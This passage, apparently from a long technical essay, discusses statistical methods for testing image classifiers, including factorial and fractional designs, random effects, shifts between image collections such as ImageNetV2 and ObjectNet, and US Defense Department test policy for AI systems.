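Blocking by scene would not remove the hand's effect, because the hand's presence changes with the rotation within each scene. The blocked test would show a rotation effect of 17 points, plus or minus 3, when the effect of rotation alone is 5. Blocking also isn't possible for every factor. People can move a mug from the kitchen to the bedroom, but they can't move the counter or the window.

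The researchers could separate the effects of the hand and rotation by making the hand a factor and photographing each object held and unheld at every rotation. But a bottle can't balance at an angle, and a transparent stand would add another unlisted object. They could instead label the hands afterwards and compare only the pictures without one. This fails if the objects that stay tilted without a hand are unusual, say mostly boxes and books. If the classifier's accuracy is 5 points higher on those objects than on the rest, it is 80% for both upright and tilted objects, and the comparison shows no rotation effect. All these remedies also require someone to realize that the hand might affect accuracy.

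### Correct effects and a wrong prediction

The right width for an interval depends on what it is meant to cover. A fixed classifier's accuracy on these 4,000 files has no sampling error. For further pictures of the same 160 scenes, the interval for a main effect is plus or minus 2.6 points, and for new scenes found in the same way it is plus or minus 6.7 points. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that the wider interval is right if the groups in the data are a sample from a larger population of groups. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, similarly separates accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

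None of these intervals applies to scenes found in a different way. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of tidy scenes and 50% of cluttered ones, and accuracy on both kinds is 10 points lower in washrooms than in kitchens. One team's scenes are two-thirds tidy, so its average accuracy is 70%. A second team uses the same factors and levels, but its workers live in smaller homes and only a third of its scenes are tidy, so its average accuracy is 60%. Both teams measure the effect of the room correctly, but predictions from the first team's results are 10 points too high for every cell of the second test.

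The factor's effect can also change. If the washroom lowers accuracy by 5 points in tidy scenes and 20 in cluttered ones, the first team finds a main effect of 10 points and the second finds 15, and each result is correct for the scenes that team used.

The first team can't solve this problem by calculation, because its interval is based on differences among its own scenes, which all come from the same mix of homes. Similarly, the sampling error of about one point on ImageNetV2 was too small to explain the accuracy drop of more than 10 points.

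Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, explain that image collections, like some opinion polls, are quota samples. The collector fixes how many pictures of each kind to include but doesn't draw them at random within each kind. The cells of a factorial test are quotas too. They show that the error in measured accuracy depends on the correlation between an image's being selected and the classifier's getting it right. If that correlation were 0.1, a collection containing half of all possible images would estimate accuracy no better than a random sample of 100. Nobody can estimate the correlation from the collected images alone.

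They conclude that there is little statistical basis for treating test sets as evidence of real-world accuracy, and that larger test sets won't help. The calculation supports the second claim better than the first, because it gives the worst error that the selection of images could cause, and the actual error may be much smaller. They also accept that a random sample is sometimes possible, for instance by taking every X-ray from one hospital over a year. Where it isn't, collecting a second set of images can show how much the choice of images matters.

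### What a single pass or fail cannot show

A test can measure the variation inside its cells only if it repeats something. With one image from each scene, about 70% of the results will be passes whether every scene has a 70% chance of success or the chances vary around an average of 70%. The two cases would look the same even with a million results.

Two images per scene can be enough to distinguish these cases. If every scene has the same 70% chance, both images will be right in 0.7², or 49%, of scenes. If the chances vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, both will be right in 0.49 + 0.04, or 53%, of scenes, and the share with one right and one wrong falls from 42% to 34%. With 160 scenes, that 8-point difference is about twice the standard error, so two images per scene would barely reveal the variation. It could be measured fairly well with 25 images per scene.

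Repeating a test of an image classifier requires a new photograph of the scene, because a trained classifier always gives the same answer to the same file. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so testers can repeat the question itself. In one comparison by NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical validity. The averages didn't show two differences between the sets. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, and the table questions varied more in difficulty.

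### Scenes and objects as random effects

Repeated scenes don't show whether a poor result comes from the scene or from the object in it. If each mug appears only in its owner's kitchen, an odd mug and a dark kitchen have the same effect on the data. The researchers can separate them by carrying several mugs to each of several kitchens, then fitting a model such as

log-odds of a correct answer = cell + scene + object

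The cell term contains the factor effects. The scene and object terms are random effects, so the model treats the kitchens and mugs as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Medlin, Haman and their colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, as summarised in Mobility Engineering Technology, recommend the same approach for a radar test spread over six days. Distance to the target is the factor, and day is a random effect because nobody needs to know how the radar performs on those particular days.

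The variance estimates show what to collect more of. Suppose that objects account for 0.02 of the between-scene variance in the earlier example, which is half of it. If a test has only five mugs, the choice of mugs alone then makes the interval on a cell's accuracy at least 12 points either way, however many kitchens and photographs the test uses.

A model in log-odds gives its intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale, but the design-effect formula needs it on the observed scale. In the example, the 0.19 would become roughly 0.3, and using that in the formula would make the interval too wide. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* therefore specifies that its figures for yes-or-no outcomes are on the observed scale. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual intervals can fail for small sets of grouped questions even after a correction for the grouping,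 and that a Bayesian model of the groups does better. This is a reason not to rely on the usual formula for a single cell with 20 scenes.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied crossed random effects to 22 tests of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The model, the task and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) all affect whether an attempt succeeds. Most combinations again had only a single pass or fail, so the researchers could not separate an interaction of all three factors from ordinary inconsistency between attempts.

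One study measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised it by less than 0.1, because there were too few scaffolds. For rankings meant to hold across different kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine tests instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. But a test could rank models very reliably and still predict their accuracy badly, because this measure is unaffected by anything that lowers every model's score equally, as the ImageNetV2 drop mostly did.

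### A second collection by another team

Measuring how far results shift between collections requires a second collection, made by a different team. That team should receive the definitions of the classes and factors but find its own homes, objects, photographers and cameras, because copying the first team's other choices would hide the variation it is trying to measure. Before anyone scores the second collection, the first team should write down the accuracy it expects in each cell.

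Blind scoring keeps people from adjusting the classifier or the test set to fit the other. The second team shouldn't see the classifier's answers while it decides which photographs to keep, and nobody should change the classifier after seeing the new labels. *Object-independent evaluation of small-data astronomical image classifiers* (2026) followed part of this procedure. Its software saved the complete predictions from all 38 model evaluations before the scoring program opened the test labels, and no result led to retraining. Because some of its 73 test objects lay in overlapping patches of sky, the study counted only 61 independent units. It still calls for independently collected objects, since blind scoring can't show how the classifiers would perform with another telescope.

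With 160 scenes in each collection, the choice of scenes alone can make the two overall accuracies differ by up to about 4.7 points, so a gap of 10 points would be clear evidence of a real shift, but a gap of 3 would not. If both teams recorded conditions such as clutter and hands, they could divide the gap into a part those conditions explain and a residual. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, do this for pairs of behavioural experiments. They first reweight the replication so that its participants' background characteristics match the original's. Next they match the variables that the treatment can change, which in a photograph would include the hand. The remaining gap is the residual. The measured variables usually explained little. Some of the experiments were too noisy to determine whether something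 unmeasured mattered, while others gave strong evidence that it did.

One extra collection shows whether there is a shift, but not how large shifts usually are. If accuracy is normally distributed across collections, two collections that are 10 points apart give an estimated standard deviation of 7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation starts at about 3 points and has no useful upper limit. With five collections, the interval would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

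Several small collections therefore estimate average accuracy more precisely than one large collection with the same total number of photographs. Suppose accuracy varies between collections with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single collection of 160 scenes then estimates the average accuracy across collections to within 10.4 points, although an interval calculated from its scenes alone would be only ±3.4 points. Four teams with 40 scenes each would estimate that average to within 5.9 points.

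## Whether a handful of factors is enough to test image recognition

One argument against factorial tests uses results from ObjectNet and ImageNetV2. Its first premise is that a factorial test predicts accuracy in the field only if accuracy depends on the listed factors, apart from variation that averages out the same way in the test and the field. Its second premise is that classifiers lost much of their accuracy on both image collections for reasons the listed factors don't explain. The conclusion is that a few factors cannot represent the images a system will be used on.

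The argument is a good objection to using factorial tests to forecast total accuracy from scenes not sampled at random. It is a weaker objection to other uses, and weaker for the best recent networks than for those of 2019.

### Forecasts, comparisons and random scenes

The first premise follows from the formula for splitting a drop. In the invented example with typical and unusual backgrounds, a tester who knew the old accuracies and the new mix of backgrounds would have forecast 70%, but the classifier scored 45%. That 25-point error equals the residual drop, as it always does when the tester forecasts by reweighting the old accuracies. So a residual drop between two image collections is also the error of a forecast that somebody could have made.

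Defenders of factorial tests can object that the tests are meant to compare conditions, not to forecast the total accuracy loss. A manufacturer doesn't need to know how often fog or low sun occurs to compare how much each lowers accuracy. If an unlisted condition lowers accuracy by the same amount in both, it doesn't affect the comparison.

But unlisted conditions can change the comparison too. The measured effect of pose was several times larger on rendered objects than on frames from home videos, so the two tests would lead a developer to opposite decisions about how much to spend on the problem. Comparisons between classifiers are more consistent across test sets. The standard ImageNet networks ranked in nearly the same order on ImageNetV2, so a test can identify the better of two such networks even if it overestimates the accuracy of both. Such rankings are less reliable for networks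 trained in different ways.

Another objection relies on random sampling. Suppose a parcel company tests a label reader on parcels drawn at random from a month's deliveries, and sorts the results by parcel size and lighting. The measured accuracy for each combination of size and lighting is then right on average for that month. Torn labels and shiny tape appear in the sample about as often as in the deliveries, even if no one listed them as factors. The factors are only used to group the results, so they don't have to explain the accuracy loss.

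This objection is correct, but only for the population that the company sampled. A sample from June may be misleading about December, and nobody can sample the deliveries of a service that hasn't started. Even returning to the same source is difficult. Recht and colleagues used the same website and the same kind of search as ImageNet's organisers and still got harder pictures. Much of the added difficulty came from matching noisy votes, a step that plain random sampling leaves out.

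A forecast also doesn't have to be exact. If a buyer requires 80% and the test gives 95%, an error of 10 points does no harm. How much margin to leave depends on how far results vary between collections, which a buyer with only one collection has no good way to estimate.

### How much the image collections prove

The second premise is less secure than the size of the ObjectNet drop suggests. Nobody has labelled rotation, viewpoint and background in ImageNet's photographs in a way that allows a comparison with ObjectNet. Depending on the assumptions, ObjectNet's three factors could leave anywhere from almost none of the drop to 36 points of it unexplained. Clutter and framing probably account for a good part of the rest, and a tester could have listed both. The drop is therefore evidence that these three factors are not enough, but not that every short list would fail.

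However, a tester has to write the list of factors before seeing the results. The specialists who built ObjectNet set out to vary whatever makes objects hard to recognise, but they left out a condition that may matter as much as rotation. Anyone who relies on a short list needs evidence that it is long enough. The missing ImageNet labels make the unexplained share of the accuracy loss uncertain, but they don't provide that evidence.

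Engstrom and colleagues' reanalysis of ImageNetV2 reduced the unexplained accuracy loss from 11.7 points to about 3.6. Many users could accept a forecast that was wrong by 4 points, but selection frequency explains the other 8 points, and a tester can't set it. A forecast based on physical conditions such as lighting and distance would have left an unknown part of the 11.7 points unexplained.

The evidence also covers only household objects and web photographs, and most of the networks tested date from 2012 to 2020. The best networks of 2025, when not trained on ImageNet's labels, lose about 5 points on ImageNetV2, and PE loses at most about 12 on ObjectNet. The unexplained part of the loss may already be too small to matter to someone using such a network.

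This objection has two limits. Similar losses occur outside the home. In the study by Cai and colleagues, networks for satellite images lost about 7 points on later pictures. Also, much of the recent networks' improvement comes from training on billions of captioned web pictures. Developers of a system for infrared or radar images have no comparable supply, so their networks may behave more like the older ones. Neither ObjectNet nor ImageNetV2 contains such images, so this is only a plausible guess.

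### Fifteen factors instead of three

If three factors are too few, a tester could add more. ImageNet-X has sixteen, of which a tester could plausibly vary fifteen. With two levels each, fifteen factors make 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Software that rendered one image a second could produce one image of each combination in about nine hours, but a team of photographers could not.

Fractional designs reduce the work by testing a carefully chosen subset of the cells. Each factor is at each of its two levels in half of the tests, so every test contributes to the estimate of every main effect, and adding a factor barely reduces precision. The disadvantage is aliasing, which means that the design estimates only the sum of several effects, and the tester has to assume that all but one of them are zero.

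The earlier mug example shows how this can go wrong. Accuracy was 90% in the kitchen from the side, 80% in the garden from the side, 70% in the kitchen from above and 40% in the garden from above. Adding a third factor, bright or dim light, brings the full test to eight combinations. A half-size test could use dim light for "kitchen, side" and "garden, above", and bright light for "garden, side" and "kitchen, above". Even if lighting had no effect, the dim pictures would average 65% and the bright ones 75%. The researcher would report that dim light lowers accuracy by 10 points, but the whole difference would come from the interaction between background and viewpoint.

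Larger fractions need weaker assumptions. These are the standard options for fifteen two-level factors:

| Cells tested | What the design estimates | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The 15 main effects | No interactions |
| 32 | The 15 main effects, and the 105 pairwise interactions only as sums of seven | No interactions among three or more factors |
| 256 | The 15 main effects and each pairwise interaction | No interactions among three or more factors |
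| 32,768 | Everything | Nothing |

The 256-cell design is feasible. With one scene per cell, 25 images per scene and the same variation between scenes as in the earlier example, the interval is plus or minus 5.3 points for each main effect and plus or minus 10.6 points for each pairwise interaction.

The evidence on interactions is mixed, but some of it favours fractional designs. The effects of rotation and small size, for example, roughly multiply, so they barely interact when accuracy is analysed on a log scale. Pairwise interactions can also warn of a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose accuracy is 80% everywhere except where dusk, snow and a steep view coincide, where it is zero. A model with main effects alone predicts 40% for that combination. Adding the pairwise interactions lowers the prediction to 10%, which is close enough to zero to signal a serious problem.

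Other results count against the assumption that few interactions matter. For example, Leclerc and colleagues' network missed the enlarged orange in one mountain scene. In the 2026 study of 64 pairings of objects and backgrounds, the same two pairings were the hardest on two sets of images. A design that tested 16 of the 64 pairings, chosen without knowing which were hard, would have had a 56% chance of missing both.

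Testing how factors interact with the object class requires especially many cells. Idrissi and colleagues found that hiding part of the object impaired recognition of snakes but not of clothes. If effects differ that much, the tester has to repeat the design for each class, and 256 cells become 12,800 for a system with fifty classes. Grouping similar classes would help if the tester knew which classes the factors affect in similar ways for a given network.

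Two levels of a factor can also be too few. In the rendered images, networks did worst when the object was turned by 90 degrees. A test that compared only upright and upside-down objects would have underestimated the effect of rotation.

So a 16-cell design is hard to justify for image recognition. The 256-cell design is reasonable for physical conditions such as light, distance and angle, though neither design covers conditions that aren't on the list.

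### How the Pentagon chooses test factors

The US military relies on designed experiments to decide whether new systems work. In operational testing, representative users try a weapon or sensor in realistic conditions before it goes into general use. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests for major programs and reports on them to Congress.

According to *Implementing Design and Analysis of Experiments*, military testing had no standard method until 2010. Representatives of the test agencies endorsed design of experiments in DOT&E's *Design of Experiments (DOE) in Test and Evaluation* (2009), and the director set out his requirements in DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010). Under the guidance, subject matter experts, including operators and engineers, should choose the factors and levels at the start of planning. The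 test should cover the factors broadly but concentrate on those of most interest, and the plan should state the test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

The director defined a designed experiment as a test of how factors affect a measured response, which fits the view that such tests compare conditions. But he also wanted the tests to evaluate the effectiveness of the whole mission in a realistic environment, which requires something closer to a forecast. He recommended using power and confidence to decide how much testing is enough. Both describe the precision of the results for the listed factors, so a test can have excellent power for fifteen of them and still give no information about a sixteenth that isn't on the list.

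The list of factors can change over time. In a later template for test plans, DOT&E asked for factors and levels refined using earlier tests and the intended mission. In DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), the director wrote that all the agencies had adopted design of experiments to some degree, but that the Navy's agency was not complying with its intent.

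Engineers can reasonably choose the factors for a radar test by expert judgement because they know from physics that distance and target size matter. They have no such theory for a trained network, so even an engineer who knows everything about cameras would not guess that a network identifies a mug partly by the coffee in it.

An official from the test office, DOT&E, told a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for fully testing AI. He said it did not yet have equivalent designs for AI. The committee reported this in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which it wrote for the Air Force. At that time DOT&E had published no formal guidance on testing AI.

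The National Academies committee was certain that deployed models would face conditions missing from their training data. It said researchers have little theoretical understanding of how models behave when noise or faulty sensors corrupt their input, and that the failures are often abrupt and hard to predict. The existing test tools focused heavily on computer vision, but they measured the accuracy of a model in isolation, not the performance of the system it was part of. The committee recommended an independent "red team", a group that attacks the system as an enemy would, and called on testers to find each model's limits and failure modes. It did not think there could be a general answer to how much testing is enough, because that depends on the risk and on what users will accept.

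In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued the first formal rules for operational testing of AI, *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024). They focus on supervised learning, which produces ordinary image classifiers, and exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning. According to the manual, AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions. If that is right, experts will have trouble naming the important factors at the outset, as the 2010 guidance calls for.

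The manual doesn't mention design of experiments or explain how to choose factors, although it refers testers to companion documents for general planning. Most of its requirements concern data. Testers must have an independent set of test data that the developers never see, with both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Model testing may include enlarging this set over time, but the manual doesn't require it. The manual suggests two possible criteria for whether a test is adequate: how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test set contains the combinations of features found in the field. It gives no thresholds for either.

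The manual suggests basing a representative test set on existing defence planning scenarios, which are experts' descriptions of possible future wars. But experts can leave a condition out of a scenario as easily as out of a list of factors. Good accuracy on the test set is also only part of what matters to a commander. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

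All this guidance is now under revision. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E says that it "remains an advocate" of design of experiments and will overhaul its test policies and manuals with its partners. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined DOT&E's reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). In a separate update, GAO gives the end of 2026 as the target date for revised test policies.

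The office has far fewer people to apply them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the Secretary of Defense ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, and staffing stood at 45 that September. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Choosing test factors depends on knowing the area being tested, and staff told the auditors that they now had to cover areas outside their background.

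Two other changes will make it harder for outside researchers to learn which factors a test covered and how well its results held up in the field. In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The 2024 manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive much of it. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department was ending public release of its weapons-testing reports.

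### What other tests would catch

The manual names several alternatives to factorial tests, which are easier to compare using one hypothetical fault. Suppose a system for spotting trucks misses 10% of ordinary trucks but half of those under a wet tarpaulin. In the field, 2% of trucks are covered this way, but nobody thought to list tarpaulins as a factor.

A factorial test that uses three clean trucks from the nearest base will include no tarpaulins. If the testers instead find a different truck in ordinary use for each of 256 scenes, about five will have tarpaulins. The extra misses on those trucks lower average accuracy by less than a point, and no factor label records what the missed trucks have in common.

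**Sampling by expected use.** The testers could instead draw 500 truck scenes at random from the places where the system will work. About ten of the trucks would have tarpaulins. The measured miss rate would be near the true 10.8%, give or take 2.7 points, even if nobody knew about the fault. This is the only alternative that estimates the failure rate in the field, but it doesn't identify the cause. Only about five of the roughly 54 misses would be covered trucks, so somebody would have to look through the pictures and notice the tarpaulins.

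Random samples also often miss rare conditions. If one truck in a thousand has some unusual feature, testers need about 3,000 independent scenes for a 95% chance of including at least one such truck. In a factorial test, they can include a rare condition as often as they like, but only if it is on their list of conditions to test.

**Combinatorial coverage**, a method from software testing, requires every pair of factor levels, or every set of three, to appear in at least one test. Fifteen two-level factors have 420 pairs of levels, and seven well-chosen tests cover them all. That is enough for many computer programs, because a program that fails on a certain pair of settings usually fails every time that pair occurs.

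A network that does badly on a pair of conditions will still get some of the photographs right. If it misses half of the trucks under those conditions, five photographs will almost certainly include a miss. But five photographs of ordinary trucks, with a miss rate of 10%, will also include a miss 41% of the time. The testers therefore need many photographs per pair, which shrinks the advantage over a fractional design. Coverage is still useful for finding combinations that a test set lacks entirely, as the manual suggests, but it would not find the tarpaulins.

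Testers can look for gaps in a test set using the network's own features, the long list of numbers it computes from each picture before giving an answer. They compute these features for their test pictures and for a batch of pictures from the field, then look for groups of field pictures that have no test pictures nearby. This doesn't require labels or a list of factors, so a group of covered trucks could stand out even if nobody had a name for what they had in common. Borji and colleagues found that AlexNet's features identified the lighting condition every time, which is a reason to think that networks record many conditions they were never trained to name.

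The method fails when the network's features don't distinguish new images from those in the test set. If the network gives a truck under a tarpaulin nearly the same feature values as a haystack, and the test set has plenty of haystacks, the comparison shows no gap. The confusion that makes the network miss the truck also keeps the testers from finding the fault. In one of the satellite networks that Cai and colleagues tested, the changed mix of features accounted for only about a quarter of the accuracy loss, which illustrates the risk. Using the features of a second, unrelated network would give some protection.

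Testers also need access to the model. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods proposed by AI researchers are inadequate for defence programs, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. The manual tries to solve this by having testers help write contract terms that provide access to models and training data.

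Red teams, simulators such as 3DB and programs that generate random inputs all look for cases where the system goes wrong. A search can try thousands of variations and concentrate on those similar to each failure, so it finds rare combinations much faster than a random sample does. But it can only find cases it can produce. A simulator without a model of a tarpaulin will never render one, and random changes to pixels won't create one either, but a red team working with a real truck might buy a tarpaulin and cover the truck with it.

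A search for failures does not measure how often they occur. Twenty failures could represent one truck in a hundred or one in a million. The failures also need checking on new pictures, because the worst of many results is partly due to chance. Those found in a simulator need checking on photographs, because results from the two did not always agree in the studio test by Leclerc and colleagues.

Differential testing, another method in the manual, runs several similar systems on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. It needs no labels. If two networks each missed half of the covered trucks independently, they would disagree about half of them, and the testers would soon notice. But networks with similar training tend to have similar weak points, and if both missed the same trucks, they would never disagree about them. Engineers from the chip maker NVIDIA told the National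 Academies committee that two networks can fail from a common cause, so multiplying their separate failure rates does not give their joint failure rate. NVIDIA's alternative is to pair a network with conventional rule-based software, which is less likely to fail in the same way.

Some makers of self-driving cars do this by saving the sensor data when the software and the human driver disagree, which picks out unusual situations from a huge amount of ordinary driving. The manual similarly requires testers to document unexpected outcomes and to support monitoring after a system enters service. These methods can reveal the problem with tarpaulins even if nobody imagined it beforehand, but only after the system has started missing trucks. Testers can then add covered and uncovered trucks as a factor in the next test, and a factorial design is a good way to measure whether rain, dusk or distance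 makes the problem worse.
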